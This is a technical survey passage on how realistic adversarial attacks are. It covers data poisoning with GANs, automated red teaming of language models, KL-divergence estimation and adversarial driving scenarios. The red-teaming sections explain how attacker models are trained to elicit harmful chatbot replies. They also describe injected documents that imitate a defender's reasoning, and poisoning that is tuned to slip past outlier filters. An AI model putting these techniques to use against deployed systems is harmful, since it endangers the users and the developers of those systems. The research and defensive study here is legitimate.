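An older attack showed that a defence's success could depend heavily on the reference data it had learned from. In the late 2010s, the leading defence was adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked versions of its training images. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked for valid images that this training had barely covered.

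On a standard set of handwritten digits, the best-known robust classifier was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, where pixel values span a range of 1. Attacks within that limit succeeded on 9.7% of ordinary test digits. Zhang and colleagues then reduced the contrast by 30% and brightened the result, which turned the black background dark grey and left the strokes white. The classifier still read 98.1% of these digits correctly, almost the same as before. But 99.95% of attacks that started from the grey versions succeeded, even under a stricter limit of 0.21 per pixel. The grey digits were readable, but the training set had none like them, and the protection against small changes did not extend to them. Zhang and colleagues explain the success of Song and colleagues' generated digits in the same way.

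They also compared three image collections by estimating the KL divergence of the test images from the training images. They reduced each image to a few numbers with a neural network and a projection, then estimated densities from those numbers.

| Collection | Estimated D(training||test), nats | Attack success on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.046 | 6.4% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.119 | 9.7% |
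| Small colour photographs (CIFAR) | 0.571 | 37.9% |

The collections fall in the same order in both columns, but three collections are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues call the estimates rough. Training and test sets are meant to come from the same distribution, so the true divergences should be close to zero. The estimates probably reflect how sparsely the training images cover the range of possible images. That would also explain why the photographs, the most varied of the three collections, were the hardest to protect.

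Zhang and colleagues tried to detect the altered digits by their distance from the nearest training images, measured on the classifier's internal features. For digits with reduced contrast and no brightening, the distances hardly changed, so this check couldn't reliably reveal the shift. A much simpler check for black pixels would have caught all of these digits, because backgrounds in the original collection are completely black and the change in contrast left no black pixels.

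## Training a generator to be both harmful and realistic

The concept-based attack relied on an image generator that had already learned the concept to make its images realistic. An attacker can also train a single generator to be both harmful and realistic, but the training must then penalise unrealistic output. Two methods are common. One trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell generated samples from real ones, and penalises the generator for samples that the discriminator identifies as generated. The other penalises the KL divergence between the generator and a reference model, a trained generative model used in place of the unknown real distribution.

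### A discriminator that learns from real examples

*Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) presents pGAN, a system that uses a discriminator to make poisoned training data look genuine. A standard generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator and a discriminator against each other, and pGAN adds a third network, a copy of the classifier under attack.

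The generator turns random numbers into examples with a label the attacker chooses. The discriminator receives these along with genuine examples of the same label, and estimates the probability d(x) that each one is genuine. The classifier trains on a mixture of genuine and poisoned examples, as the real victim would. The generator's training minimises

α·V − (1 − α)·C, where V = E_P[log d(x)] + E_Q[log(1 − d(x))].

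V is high when the discriminator separates the two kinds of example well, and C is the classifier's loss, which measures how badly it fits its training data. Dividing by 1 − α shows that α/(1 − α) corresponds to λ, the weight on the attacker's penalty for being unrealistic. This weight is 0.11 at α = 0.1 and 9 at α = 0.9. The generator can change C only through the poisoned examples, so training pushes it towards examples that the classifier has trouble fitting. C is a proxy for the attacker's real goal, which is to cause errors on clean data.

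At α = 1, pGAN is an ordinary GAN and learns to copy the genuine examples. At α = 0, nothing keeps its output realistic. Muñoz-González and colleagues showed this with two overlapping clouds of points in a plane, one green and one blue, and poisoned points labelled green. At α = 1, the poisoned points matched the green cloud. As α fell, they moved towards the region where the clouds overlap, and at α = 0.2 most of them still didn't stand out as outliers. At α = 0, they were far from the overlap.

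The discriminator is closely related to KL divergence. The best possible discriminator outputs d(x) = P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), and V is then −1.39 when the two distributions are identical and zero when they don't overlap. An impossible example therefore adds a limited penalty, although it makes the KL divergence infinite. With a low α, the generator might produce unrealistic examples despite incurring the full penalty.

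In practice, though, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained the generator with −log d(x) instead of log(1 − d(x)), because it gives a stronger signal early in training. With the best possible discriminator, this loss averaged over the attack is between D(Q||P) and D(Q||P) + 0.69 nats. A real discriminator has limited size and training data, so the penalty covers only the differences the discriminator has learned to detect.

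### Poisoned digits that were too typical

The main experiment used handwritten 3s and 5s, with the poisoned digits labelled 5. Before training the classifier, the defender applied an outlier filter that measured each digit's distance from trusted examples with the same label. The threshold let through 95% of genuine digits. With α = 0.1 and poisoned digits making up 40% of the training set, the classifier's error rate rose from 2.5% to over 12%. Higher values of α raised the error rate less.

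When 40% of the training data was poisoned, about four in five of the digits labelled 5 were fake, because the poisoned digits replaced genuine 5s. Causing one particular mistake took far less poisoned data. In a test with all ten digits and 4% poisoned data, the classifier misread 3s as 5s 13.1% of the time, up from 1.1%, while the overall error rate rose only slightly. Indiscriminate attacks did less damage as the training set grew, even though the poisoned share stayed at 20%.

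Surprisingly, for every α of 0.1 or more, the filter rejected a smaller share of the poisoned digits than of the genuine ones. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that the generator seldom produced digits in regions where genuine examples are rare, whereas real handwriting includes some very odd 5s, which the filter rejected. Even at α = 0 the filter didn't reject many poisoned digits, perhaps because 3s and 5s look alike, so it wasn't a demanding test of realism.

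Data that are too typical still differ from real data. If a generator copies genuine digits exactly but leaves out the strangest 5%, D(Q||P) is only 0.05 nats per digit, while D(P||Q) is infinite. A filter that judges one digit at a time cannot detect the omission. But only 0.6% of batches of 100 genuine digits would contain none of the strange ones, so someone who examined a whole batch from the generator could notice that they were missing.

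Generative poisoning has since spread to other kinds of system. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two later attacks that use GANs. One used synthetic examples against federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and degraded the model even early in training. The other fed false usage records to a service that recommends cloud software, and distorted its rankings without being detected immediately. Zhao and colleagues add that generators produce poisoned data far more efficiently than methods that optimise each record, but usually require the attacker to know something about the target model.

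### A language model that attacks another

Attackers who generate text can use a language model instead of training a discriminator, which is simpler because the model already assigns a probability to any text. This method is mainly used in automated red teaming, where developers train one language model to find prompts that make another misbehave, so they can fix the failures before release.

Later work followed the setup in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was the same underlying model with different instructions. The attacker wrote a question, the chatbot replied, and a classifier estimated the probability that the reply was offensive. Without further training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, 3.7% of which drew offensive replies.

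Perez and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked and continued with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high scores more likely. To keep the attacker from repeating a single successful question, they added a penalty for KL divergence from the model at the start of reinforcement learning, giving the penalty weight α and the score weight 1 − α. At α = 0.4, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human adversaries. At α = 0.3, more than 40% of questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well.

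*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives a second reason for the penalty, which is to keep the prompts close to natural language and avoid gibberish. The usual objective is

E_Q[L] − λ·D(Q||P_ref),

where L(x) is the average probability, according to the classifier, that the reply to prompt x is harmful, and P_ref is the reference model's distribution. During training, the attacker writes a prompt, and both models report how probable it is. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over many prompts, estimates the divergence.

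This is the attacker's objective from the strength–divergence frontier with P_ref in place of P. The ideal attacker is therefore a tilted reference model, as Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, also point out:

Q*(x) ∝ P_ref(x)·exp(L(x)/λ).

Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's prompts always succeeds and the rest never do. At λ = 1, the ideal attacker succeeds 0.27% of the time, only slightly above the reference model's 0.1%. At λ = 0.2 it succeeds 13% of the time, and at λ = 0.1, 96%. A fairly small change in the penalty weight can turn an almost harmless attacker into one that nearly always succeeds, which helps explain why people find the weight hard to set.

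### Gibberish, repetition and vague requests

Classifiers learn from ordinary text, and their scores for other text can be arbitrary. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers give some gibberish a harm score of around 0.2 to 0.3. That is too low to count as a successful attack, but most prompts score close to zero early in training, so the attacker is still rewarded for writing gibberish. In the paper's experiments, attackers trained without a realism constraint kept producing gibberish and found no successful attacks.

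A stronger search can find nonsense that scores much higher. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) shows this with reward models. Its attacker is a language model that writes ordinary text, but a scrambled mapping then replaces the tokens, so the reward model receives text with no linguistic meaning. A KL penalty on the attacker's original text would be useless here, because it would measure the realism of text that the reward model never receives.

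Attackers can sometimes exploit their reward with fluent prompts, which a realism penalty does little to prevent. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) first trained attackers against simple automatic detectors, one for each type of failure. The detector for malicious software measured attack strength poorly because it checked only whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to make ordinary, vague requests for a security script. These often produced code, which earned a reward whether or not it could harm anyone.

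Training the attacker was much less trouble after the score and the instructions were changed. A language model judged each reply against a list of questions written for the attacker's goal, and the attacker received varied, detailed instructions about what to attempt. The trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the goals it had trained on, compared with 33.9% for the same model without training. On new goals, where different detectors judged success, the trained attacker succeeded 29.4% of the time and the untrained model 20.9%. The trained attacker's successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. These figures come from single training runs.

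The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. In the ideal solution, a reward of 1 would multiply a prompt's probability by e^1000 relative to a prompt with no reward, so the penalty put almost no limit on how far the attacker could move towards successful prompts. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the detailed instructions and the varied scoring kept the attacker from exploiting its reward.

### Sampling failures in proportion to their reward

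Even with a KL penalty, reinforcement learning often concentrates on a few prompts that work. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, tried a different training method, the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which aims to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. They gave each prompt the reward

R(x) = exp(L(x)/β)·P_ref(x)^(1/γ),

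with L(x) now the average logarithm of the harm probability. When γ = 1, this is the tilted reference model again, with β as the price λ. What changes is the training loss, which for a single prompt is

(log Z + log Q(x) − log R(x))².

Z is a number learned during training. The loss is zero for every prompt only if Q(x) = R(x)/Z. An attacker that keeps writing the same prompt gives it a higher probability than R(x)/Z, and the loss pushes that probability back down.

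Lee and colleagues had trouble balancing harm and natural wording in the reward. In one example, three grammatical prompts had almost the same harm score, but the logarithms of their reference-model terms were −83, −88 and −26. With these rewards, the attacker should write the third prompt more than 10^24 times as often as either of the others. The first two were more awkwardly worded and also longer, which lowers the probability of the whole text, but the difference is so large that the attacker will never write them. Reducing β gives more weight to harm, but the attacker then tends to write odd text that the classifier misjudges. If γ is reduced instead, natural wording counts for more and the attacker writes fluent prompts that do no harm.

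To fix this, they added a second stage of training. They saved every prompt from the first stage that passed separate minimums for harm and naturalness, then returned to the original model and trained it to imitate the saved prompts. Each saved prompt counts equally in this stage, no matter how far it exceeds the minimums, so the exact values of β and γ matter less. The second stage took under 5% of the total training time.

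### When the penalty hides unfamiliar failures

Among equally harmful prompts, a KL penalty preserves the reference model's proportions. An attacker needs this to blend in, but it can be a drawback for a tester who wants to find as many different failures as possible. Suppose the reference model writes one of two equally harmful prompts 1,000 times as often as the other. The ideal attacker does the same, so on average the tester has to read about a thousand successful prompts to see the rarer one once.

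*PISmith* (2026) makes this objection by splitting the divergence in two:

D(Q||P_ref) = −H(Q) + H(Q, P_ref).

H(Q) is the attacker's entropy, which measures how varied its prompts are. H(Q, P_ref) measures how unlikely those prompts are, on average, under the reference model. Penalising the divergence therefore encourages variety, which helps a tester, but also discourages prompts that the reference model would rarely write. The reference model is a general-purpose language model with no knowledge of effective attacks, so *PISmith* argues that this second effect makes such attacks harder to discover. It drops the KL penalty and rewards entropy directly, although an entropy reward alone does not keep the text readable.

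Kwon and colleagues replace the penalty with a threshold. For each prompt, they average the log-probabilities of the few tokens that the reference model rated least likely. If the average is below the threshold, the reward is zero. Otherwise the reward depends only on harm. Gibberish fails because it contains many improbable tokens, but a fluent prompt on an unusual subject can pass, and its reward is then not reduced for being unusual. A threshold on the log-probability of the whole prompt is simpler, but it makes long prompts and prompts with rare words, such as names, more likely to fail.

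They compared these rules using small models with 1.5 billion parameters as attacker and victim. Each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts, and a program grouped the successful prompts by meaning to count distinct attacks.

| Realism rule | Distinct attacks, earlier GFlowNet loss | Distinct attacks, new loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by the reference model's probability | 14 | 20 |
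| Minimum probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Minimum for the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the KL-style reward with a minimum of either kind. The new loss also helped. It compares prompts in pairs and checks whether the ratio of their probabilities matches the ratio of their rewards. The normalizing constant Z cancels out of this comparison, so the system no longer has to estimate Z, a step that had made training unstable.

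The complete method also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since those differences are mostly noise. It found 134 distinct attacks, and 92.6% of its prompts succeeded. The earlier GFlowNet had a similar success rate, 93.8%, but found only about 18 distinct attacks. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, had a 91.7% success rate but found only three. Adding a reward for novelty to PPO raised the count only to four and cut the success rate to 36.8%.

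Counts of this kind depend on how the program measures similarity. Yun and colleagues found that prompts that looked varied on the usual measure could still nearly all belong to a few categories of harm. A better test is whether training a model to refuse one method's attacks protects it against another's. After Kwon and colleagues trained the victim model to refuse the earlier GFlowNet's prompts, 22.5% of the new method's prompts still succeeded. When they trained it to refuse the new method's prompts instead, 0.03% of the earlier GFlowNet's prompts succeeded.

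The minimum standard gives up some realism in return. If an attacker writes the two equally harmful prompts from the earlier example equally often, the tester finds both almost immediately, but the divergence is 2.8 nats higher than if the attacker had kept the reference model's proportions. The extra divergence hardly matters to a tester, but it would make a real attacker who sent many such prompts easier to detect.

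### Removing the easy failures

Yun and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the victim. In their method, Active Attacks, the attacker trains for a while, and the victim then learns to refuse the prompts that worked, so those prompts stop earning a reward. The attacker then returns to its original state, and the cycle repeats several times. In the formula for the tilted reference model, L(x) falls to nearly zero for failures the attacker has already found, so the remaining failures make up more of the attacker's output, even if the reference model seldom produces them.

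Active Attacks added this to a GFlowNet and compared it with the same GFlowNet attacking a fixed victim. Only 0.07% of the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks succeeded against a model trained on the Active Attacks prompts, while 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts succeeded against a model trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts. Averaged over four victims, models trained on the Active Attacks prompts resisted 99.71% of attacks from all the methods in the study, compared with 91.00% for models trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts. The extra rounds added about 6% to the training time.

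This only works for an attacker who can retrain the victim model or a good copy of it. A developer can do that easily, but a criminal attacking somebody else's chatbot usually can't.

### The reference model is not the users

All these penalties measure distance from a reference model, and a system in service receives its data from users. For any attack distribution Q,

D(Q||P) = D(Q||P_ref) + E_Q[log(P_ref(x)/P(x))].

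The KL penalty controls the first term on the right. The second term depends on how much more often the reference model writes the attacker's prompts than real users do, and training never measures it.

An attacker's divergence from real traffic can be much larger than its divergence from the reference model, because the reference model is often the attacker's starting version, and researchers tend to start from a model that already writes attacks. Perez and colleagues measured divergence from a model they had tuned on successful questions. Kwon and colleagues started with an attacker they had tuned on published collections of harmful requests. Suppose one in 10,000 real messages is a harmful request, and the reference model writes only harmful requests, in the same proportions as real users do. An attacker identical to the reference model has zero divergence from it, but diverges from real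 traffic by ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats per message.

The penalty can also steer the attacker away from realistic prompts. Real users make typing mistakes, paste in fragments of code and switch languages mid-sentence. A reference model that rarely writes such things will give them a low probability, so the penalty will discourage them even though they would look normal in the system's logs.

Two sets of prompts can score similarly on difficulty and variety but differ in content. The questions at α = 0.4 matched the human adversaries' on both measures, but Perez and colleagues found that 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for any attacker trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% for the untrained one. Even the human adversaries were a poor sample of the chatbot's users, because they were paid to provoke it.

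What counts as real data also depends on where the text enters the system. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that trained against a series of defenders and had some success against all of them. It plants some of its attacks in documents or other material that the defender reads while working. One such attack imitates the defender's own chain of reasoning. A language model could easily give this text a high probability because it resembles model output, but hardly any ordinary documents contain it.

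pGAN doesn't have this problem, because its discriminator learns from genuine examples of the data it is imitating. A developer with records of real conversations could do something similar for text, either by training a discriminator on them or by training the reference model on them. The penalty would then measure distance from the users' messages, as far as a finite sample of them allows.

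## Measuring realism from samples

A discriminator can guide a generator's training even if it doesn't reliably estimate how far the attack is from real data. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (2018) used classifiers to estimate the KL divergence between two normal distributions. The estimates were inaccurate for every number of dimensions tested, but training against them still reduced the true divergence in one and ten dimensions. Reporting an attack's realism, or keeping its divergence within a budget in nats, requires a more accurate estimate.

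Computing D(Q||P) requires the probability of each input under both distributions, but researchers usually have only a finite set of records from each.

### Estimating KL divergence

The obvious method is to sort the records into bins and treat each bin's share of the records as its probability. Suppose a tester notes the hardest braking in each of 100 real encounters and 100 generated ones, using four bins that are each 2 m/s² wide. From gentlest to hardest, the real counts are 60, 30, 10 and 0, and the generated counts are 40, 30, 20 and 10. The last bin has ten generated encounters and no real ones, so the estimated divergence is infinite.

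The tester could merge bins until none is empty, or add a small constant to every count. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) gives the usual formula for adding a constant. With n records, K bins and a constant γ, the estimated probability of bin i is (nᵢ + γ)/(n + Kγ), where nᵢ is the number of records in bin i. Common choices for γ are 1 and ½.

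| Treatment of the same 200 encounters | Estimated divergence, nats |
|---|---|
| Four bins, counts unchanged | infinite |
| Four bins, 0.01 added to each count | 0.67 |
| Four bins, ½ added to each count | 0.29 |
| Four bins, 1 added to each count | 0.23 |
| Hardest two bins merged | 0.17 |
| Two bins, split at 4 m/s² | 0.15 |

None of these answers is right, because the data don't show how often very hard braking happens. If it happens in 1% of encounters, more than a third of samples of 100 will contain none, and the last bin should contribute 0.23 nats. If it happens once in a million encounters, the bin should contribute 1.15 nats. Chance also adds to the total, since two samples of 100 from the same distribution, sorted into four bins, differ by about 0.03 nats on average.

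More features make this much worse. Ten bins for each of six features give a million combinations. That is about twice the number of scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded driving that many of the studies below use. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) notes that the sample size needed to estimate KL divergence generally grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

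Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins. Where records are dense, each one has a close neighbour, so the distance to the nearest record indicates the density. For each attack record i, let ρᵢ be the distance to the nearest other attack record and νᵢ the distance to the nearest real one. With d features, n attack records and m real ones, the estimate for large samples is

D(Q||P) ≈ (d/n)·Σ ln(νᵢ/ρᵢ) + ln(m/(n − 1)).

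*A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026) explains the nearest-neighbour estimate of KL divergence as the difference between two estimated log-densities. If the nearest real record to an attack record is typically twice as far away as the nearest other attack record, and the samples are large and equal in size, the estimate is 2.1 nats with three features and 21 nats with thirty. The same small percentage error in the distances therefore changes the estimate ten times as much with thirty features. The estimate also depends on the units, because measuring speed in different units changes which records are neighbours, although the true divergence stays the same.

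*Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) proves that the worst-case error of this method shrinks about as fast as any method's can once samples are large. This guarantee is of little help if it requires more records than anyone has. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) tested the method on simple binary images with a known divergence. The estimates were reliable between 6 and 15 dimensions but increasingly too low above 15. An attacker who trusted the low estimates would think the attack more realistic than it was.

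The third approach is to train a classifier on equal numbers of attack and real records. If the classifier gives a record a probability c of being an attack, then c/(1 − c) estimates Q(x)/P(x), and the average logarithm of this ratio over fresh attack records estimates D(Q||P). This works with many features, but the estimate is poor when the two sets hardly overlap. For example, if two normal distributions have means eight standard deviations apart, the true log-ratio changes by 8 nats per standard deviation, and the divergence is 32 nats. A thousand records from each will usually leave a clear gap between the two groups. The classifier's boundary can then be arbitrarily steep without misclassifying any of these records, so the estimated ratio can grow without limit.

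*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that classifiers typically work when the divergence is below about 20 nats. Above that, exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly. The limit is rough, since *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows noticeably wrong ratios for a pair of two-dimensional normal distributions only 9 nats apart.

Researchers can check any estimator by splitting the real data in half and estimating the divergence between the halves. The true divergence is zero, so the estimate shows how much of a reported divergence comes from the method itself.

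### Other measures of distance

Because of these problems, most studies report something other than KL divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS = ½·D(P||M) + ½·D(Q||M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, which is about 0.69 nats or 1 bit. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, so 0.1 in one paper may correspond to 0.01 in another.

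The upper limit on the Jensen–Shannon divergence makes it easy to use but hides the difference between rare and impossible events. In the earlier example of the car and the wall, the divergence is 0.0035 nats whether the strange 1% of encounters are impossible or one-in-a-million events.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For one feature and two samples of equal size, sorting both samples and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank gives the distance in the feature's own units. For the earlier whole-degree thermometer with 0.1 added to every reading, it is only 0.1 degrees, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum because the two sets of readings share no values. However, the Wasserstein distance gives little weight to rare extremes. Braking 5 m/s² harder in 1% of encounters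 and braking 0.05 m/s² harder in all of them both give a distance of 0.05 m/s², although only the first is likely to cause a crash.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs a function k that scores the similarity of two records, often one that falls from 1 towards 0 as they get further apart. With x and x′ drawn from P, and y and y′ from Q,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)].

If the distributions are the same, records are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the result is zero. MMD needs no density estimates, so it is also popular in the batch detectors described later. But it depends heavily on k. If the similarity falls off too slowly, MMD responds to little except differences in the averages, and if it falls off too fast, nearly every pair of records counts as unrelated.

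### Comparing features one at a time

The most common mistake is to calculate one of these measures separately for each feature and treat low scores on every feature as evidence that the data are realistic. *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (2026) adds up one-feature KL divergences in one of its experiments, which is correct there because the features are independent, but features in real data rarely are.

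Imagine two datasets of 100 encounters, each with 50 fast cars and 50 slow ones, 50 short gaps to the car in front and 50 long ones. In the real data, 45 of the slow cars have short gaps and 45 of the fast cars have long gaps, with five encounters in each of the other two combinations. The attacker reverses this, so 45 fast cars follow closely and 45 slow cars hang back. The distribution of speeds is identical in the two datasets, and so is the distribution of gaps. Every one-feature measure is therefore zero, but the joint divergence is

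D(Q||P) = 0.9·ln 9 − 0.1·ln 9 = 1.76 nats per encounter.

The attacker has made the dangerous combination nine times as common. For two normally distributed features with correlation r in one dataset and −r in the other, the divergence is 2r²/(1 − r²), which is 3.6 nats at r = 0.8 and about 98 nats at r = 0.99. Again, each feature on its own has the same distribution in both datasets.

MMD can fail in the same way. If k is the sum of one similarity score for speed and another for the gap, MMD is zero in this example. To detect the difference, k has to score speed and gap together.

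Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, built an attack that exploits this blind spot. They made a finely binned histogram of each feature, then replaced some of an input's values with random draws from the matching histograms. They kept the altered input if it changed the classifier's prediction and otherwise tried again, up to 100 times. They attacked six classifiers, including two for particle collisions, one for rain forecasts and one for deaths in intensive care.

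For the particle classifiers, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between original and altered features was around 0.01. Squaring this gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0001, which for small differences corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.0004 nats per feature. A gradient-based attack that fooled the classifiers about as often produced distances two to ten times as large. Flek and colleagues also calculated the correlation between every pair of features before and after the attack, and averaged the absolute changes. This average rose with the number of features they redrew, and the correlations vanished when they redrew all of them.

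A correlation matrix is a much better check than separate histograms, but it records only linear relationships, and averaging can hide a large change. The larger particle classifier has 87 features, so reversing one correlation from 0.8 to −0.8 would change the average by only 0.0004.

It is also unclear how many of these attacks caused real errors. Flek and colleagues count an attack as successful when the classifier's answer changes, but redrawing hundreds of pixels independently can leave no recognisable digit for it to misread. Similarly, a redrawn particle collision may violate conservation of energy, which relates a particle's mass to the momentum of what it decays into.

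Large measured distances are also a poor guide to harm. In *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tampered with the records used to train generators of synthetic tables. When they kept only the most informative 10% of features, the Wasserstein distance rose by 2,927% and the accuracy of a neural network trained on the output fell by 9%. When they kept 50%, the distance rose by only 430%, but accuracy fell by 23%. These results don't fit well with their assumption that an attacker who maximises the distance from real data will also do the most damage to users of the tables.

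### Driving scenarios

Most studies of generated traffic compare speeds and accelerations one at a time. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that places an attacking vehicle in contact with the tested car, then works backwards to predict how the vehicle could have got there. The paper compares this generator with three earlier ones on 500 recorded scenes, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between generated and recorded motion.

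| Generator | Collision rate | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 47% | 0.137 | 0.480 |
| STRIVE | 53% | 0.117 | 0.432 |
| SEAL | 58% | 0.239 | 0.561 |
| Adv-BMT | 100% | 0.142 | 0.435 |

Adv-BMT nearly doubles STRIVE's collision rate with hardly any more divergence. But in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that 62.3% of the attacking vehicle's paths in Adv-BMT crossed the edge of the road, even though it had the lowest speed divergence of the four main methods they compared. Speed divergence measures how fast cars drive, not where, so it doesn't detect a car leaving the road at a normal speed.

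The scores also vary between studies. Adv-BMT's acceleration divergence is 0.435 in the original paper, 0.302 in Kim and Choi's, and 0.603 in *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026). In the original paper, CAT is slightly more realistic than Adv-BMT on speed and less realistic on acceleration, while Kim and Choi find the opposite on both. The studies used different scenes, and in the original comparison Adv-BMT had to take over an existing vehicle instead of adding a new one. Differences in binning or sampling rate could also matter, so divergences from different papers should not be ranked together.

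Numbers from a single study can still show the trade-off. Cui and colleagues use a model of ordinary driving that assigns a probability to each of 3,969 possible movements at each step. The attacking vehicle takes whichever of the n most probable movements brings it closest to the tested car, unless that movement would make a crash unavoidable.

| Movements allowed | Collision rate | Share of scenarios a responsive driver survives | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
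|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

These results have the shape of the strength–divergence frontier. Going from 10 movements to 20 adds 56 percentage points to the collision rate and almost nothing to the divergence, while going from 20 to 100 adds only four points and more than triples the speed divergence. The last acceleration figure is above 0.69, so these values must be in bits or be square roots of divergences. The rule doesn't limit KL divergence directly, because the twentieth most probable movement may still be very improbable when the model assigns most of the probability to a few movements.

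The middle column measures something the distances don't. The collision rate comes from a tested car that replays its recorded path without reacting. Cui and colleagues then put a planning program in control to see whether a driver who reacted could avoid the crash. The program avoided it in only 32.4% of Adv-BMT's scenarios.

Other studies measure realism by counting how often scenarios break rules. *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) counts how often vehicles leave the road or hit vehicles other than the tested car. Its generator is a diffusion model steered by an objective that a language model writes from a plain-English request. It caused collisions in 40.8% of scenarios, compared with 22.7% for the older generator STRIVE. Its attacking vehicle left the road less often than STRIVE's (12.5% of scenarios against 18.9%) but hit vehicles other than the tested car more often (4.9%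 against 0.9%).

The no-attack row is the most informative in their results. With the attack switched off, the tested car was hit in only 1.3% of scenarios, but the vehicle that would have been the attacker still left the road in 11.4%. Most of the off-road driving therefore comes from the model's imperfect imitation of traffic, and the attack adds about one percentage point. Requesting a "strong" attack instead of a medium one raised the off-road rate to 14.5% and slightly lowered the collision rate.

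Rules catch impossible events but not improbable ones. Traffic in which every car drove at exactly 30 km/h would break none of them.

### Which real data?

The last two evaluations penalize a generator when its vehicles leave the road, but *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does not, because vehicles in real crashes often do so. They extracted the paths of 385 vehicles and other road users from surveillance videos of 144 crashes, and used them to refine a model that places similar driving behaviour close together. From a set of candidate paths that come near the tested car, their method picks the one most similar to known unsafe driving. They added this step to CAT and SEAL, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the attacking vehicle's accelerations and those in its original recording.

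| Scenarios | Success rate of tested drivers | Acceleration distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real, ordinary | 55.5% | 0.032 |
| Real, chosen for risk | 37.1% | 0.050 |
| GOOSE | 42.1% | 0.617 |
| CAT | 32.1% | 0.291 |
| CAT with crash data | 39.2% | 0.281 |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 0.160 |
| SEAL with crash data | 39.1% | 0.117 |

Using crash data made the scenarios more realistic by this measure but less damaging, as expected from the frontier. The distance for changes of heading was between 0.12 and 0.14 for every row, real or generated, so it didn't help tell them apart. The risky real scenes defeated more drivers than either version with crash data, at less than half the distance.

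Those risky scenes still scored worse than ordinary ones, though every vehicle in them was real. A real crash would presumably score worse again, since drivers brake and swerve far harder in one than they normally do. If crashes make up a share p of real encounters and a generator produces nothing but crashes, then

D(Q||P) = ln(1/p) + D(Q||P_crash),

where P_crash is the distribution of real crashes. With one crash per 100,000 encounters, the first term is 11.5 nats, and no generator of crashes can avoid it. The second term is the part that better modelling can reduce, and it is the one a tester should care about. An attacker who has to get past a detector needs the total to be small.

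Estimating the second term requires a good sample of crashes, but Stoler and colleagues' sample is small and selective. They dropped videos that showed unavoidable collisions or were too poor in quality to process, and they estimated the vehicles' positions from the footage.

Another way to judge scenarios is to train a driving program on them and test it on real recordings. The studies disagree here too. Liu, Peng and colleagues found that adding Adv-BMT scenarios to the training data cut collisions in ordinary recorded scenes from 14% to 11%. In Kim and Choi's test, training on Adv-BMT scenarios raised collisions from 17% to 20% in ordinary scenes and from 32% to 38% in risky ones. Training on Kim and Choi's own scenarios, which start from more plausible collisions, cut collisions in risky scenes to 22%.

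### Network traffic and valid records

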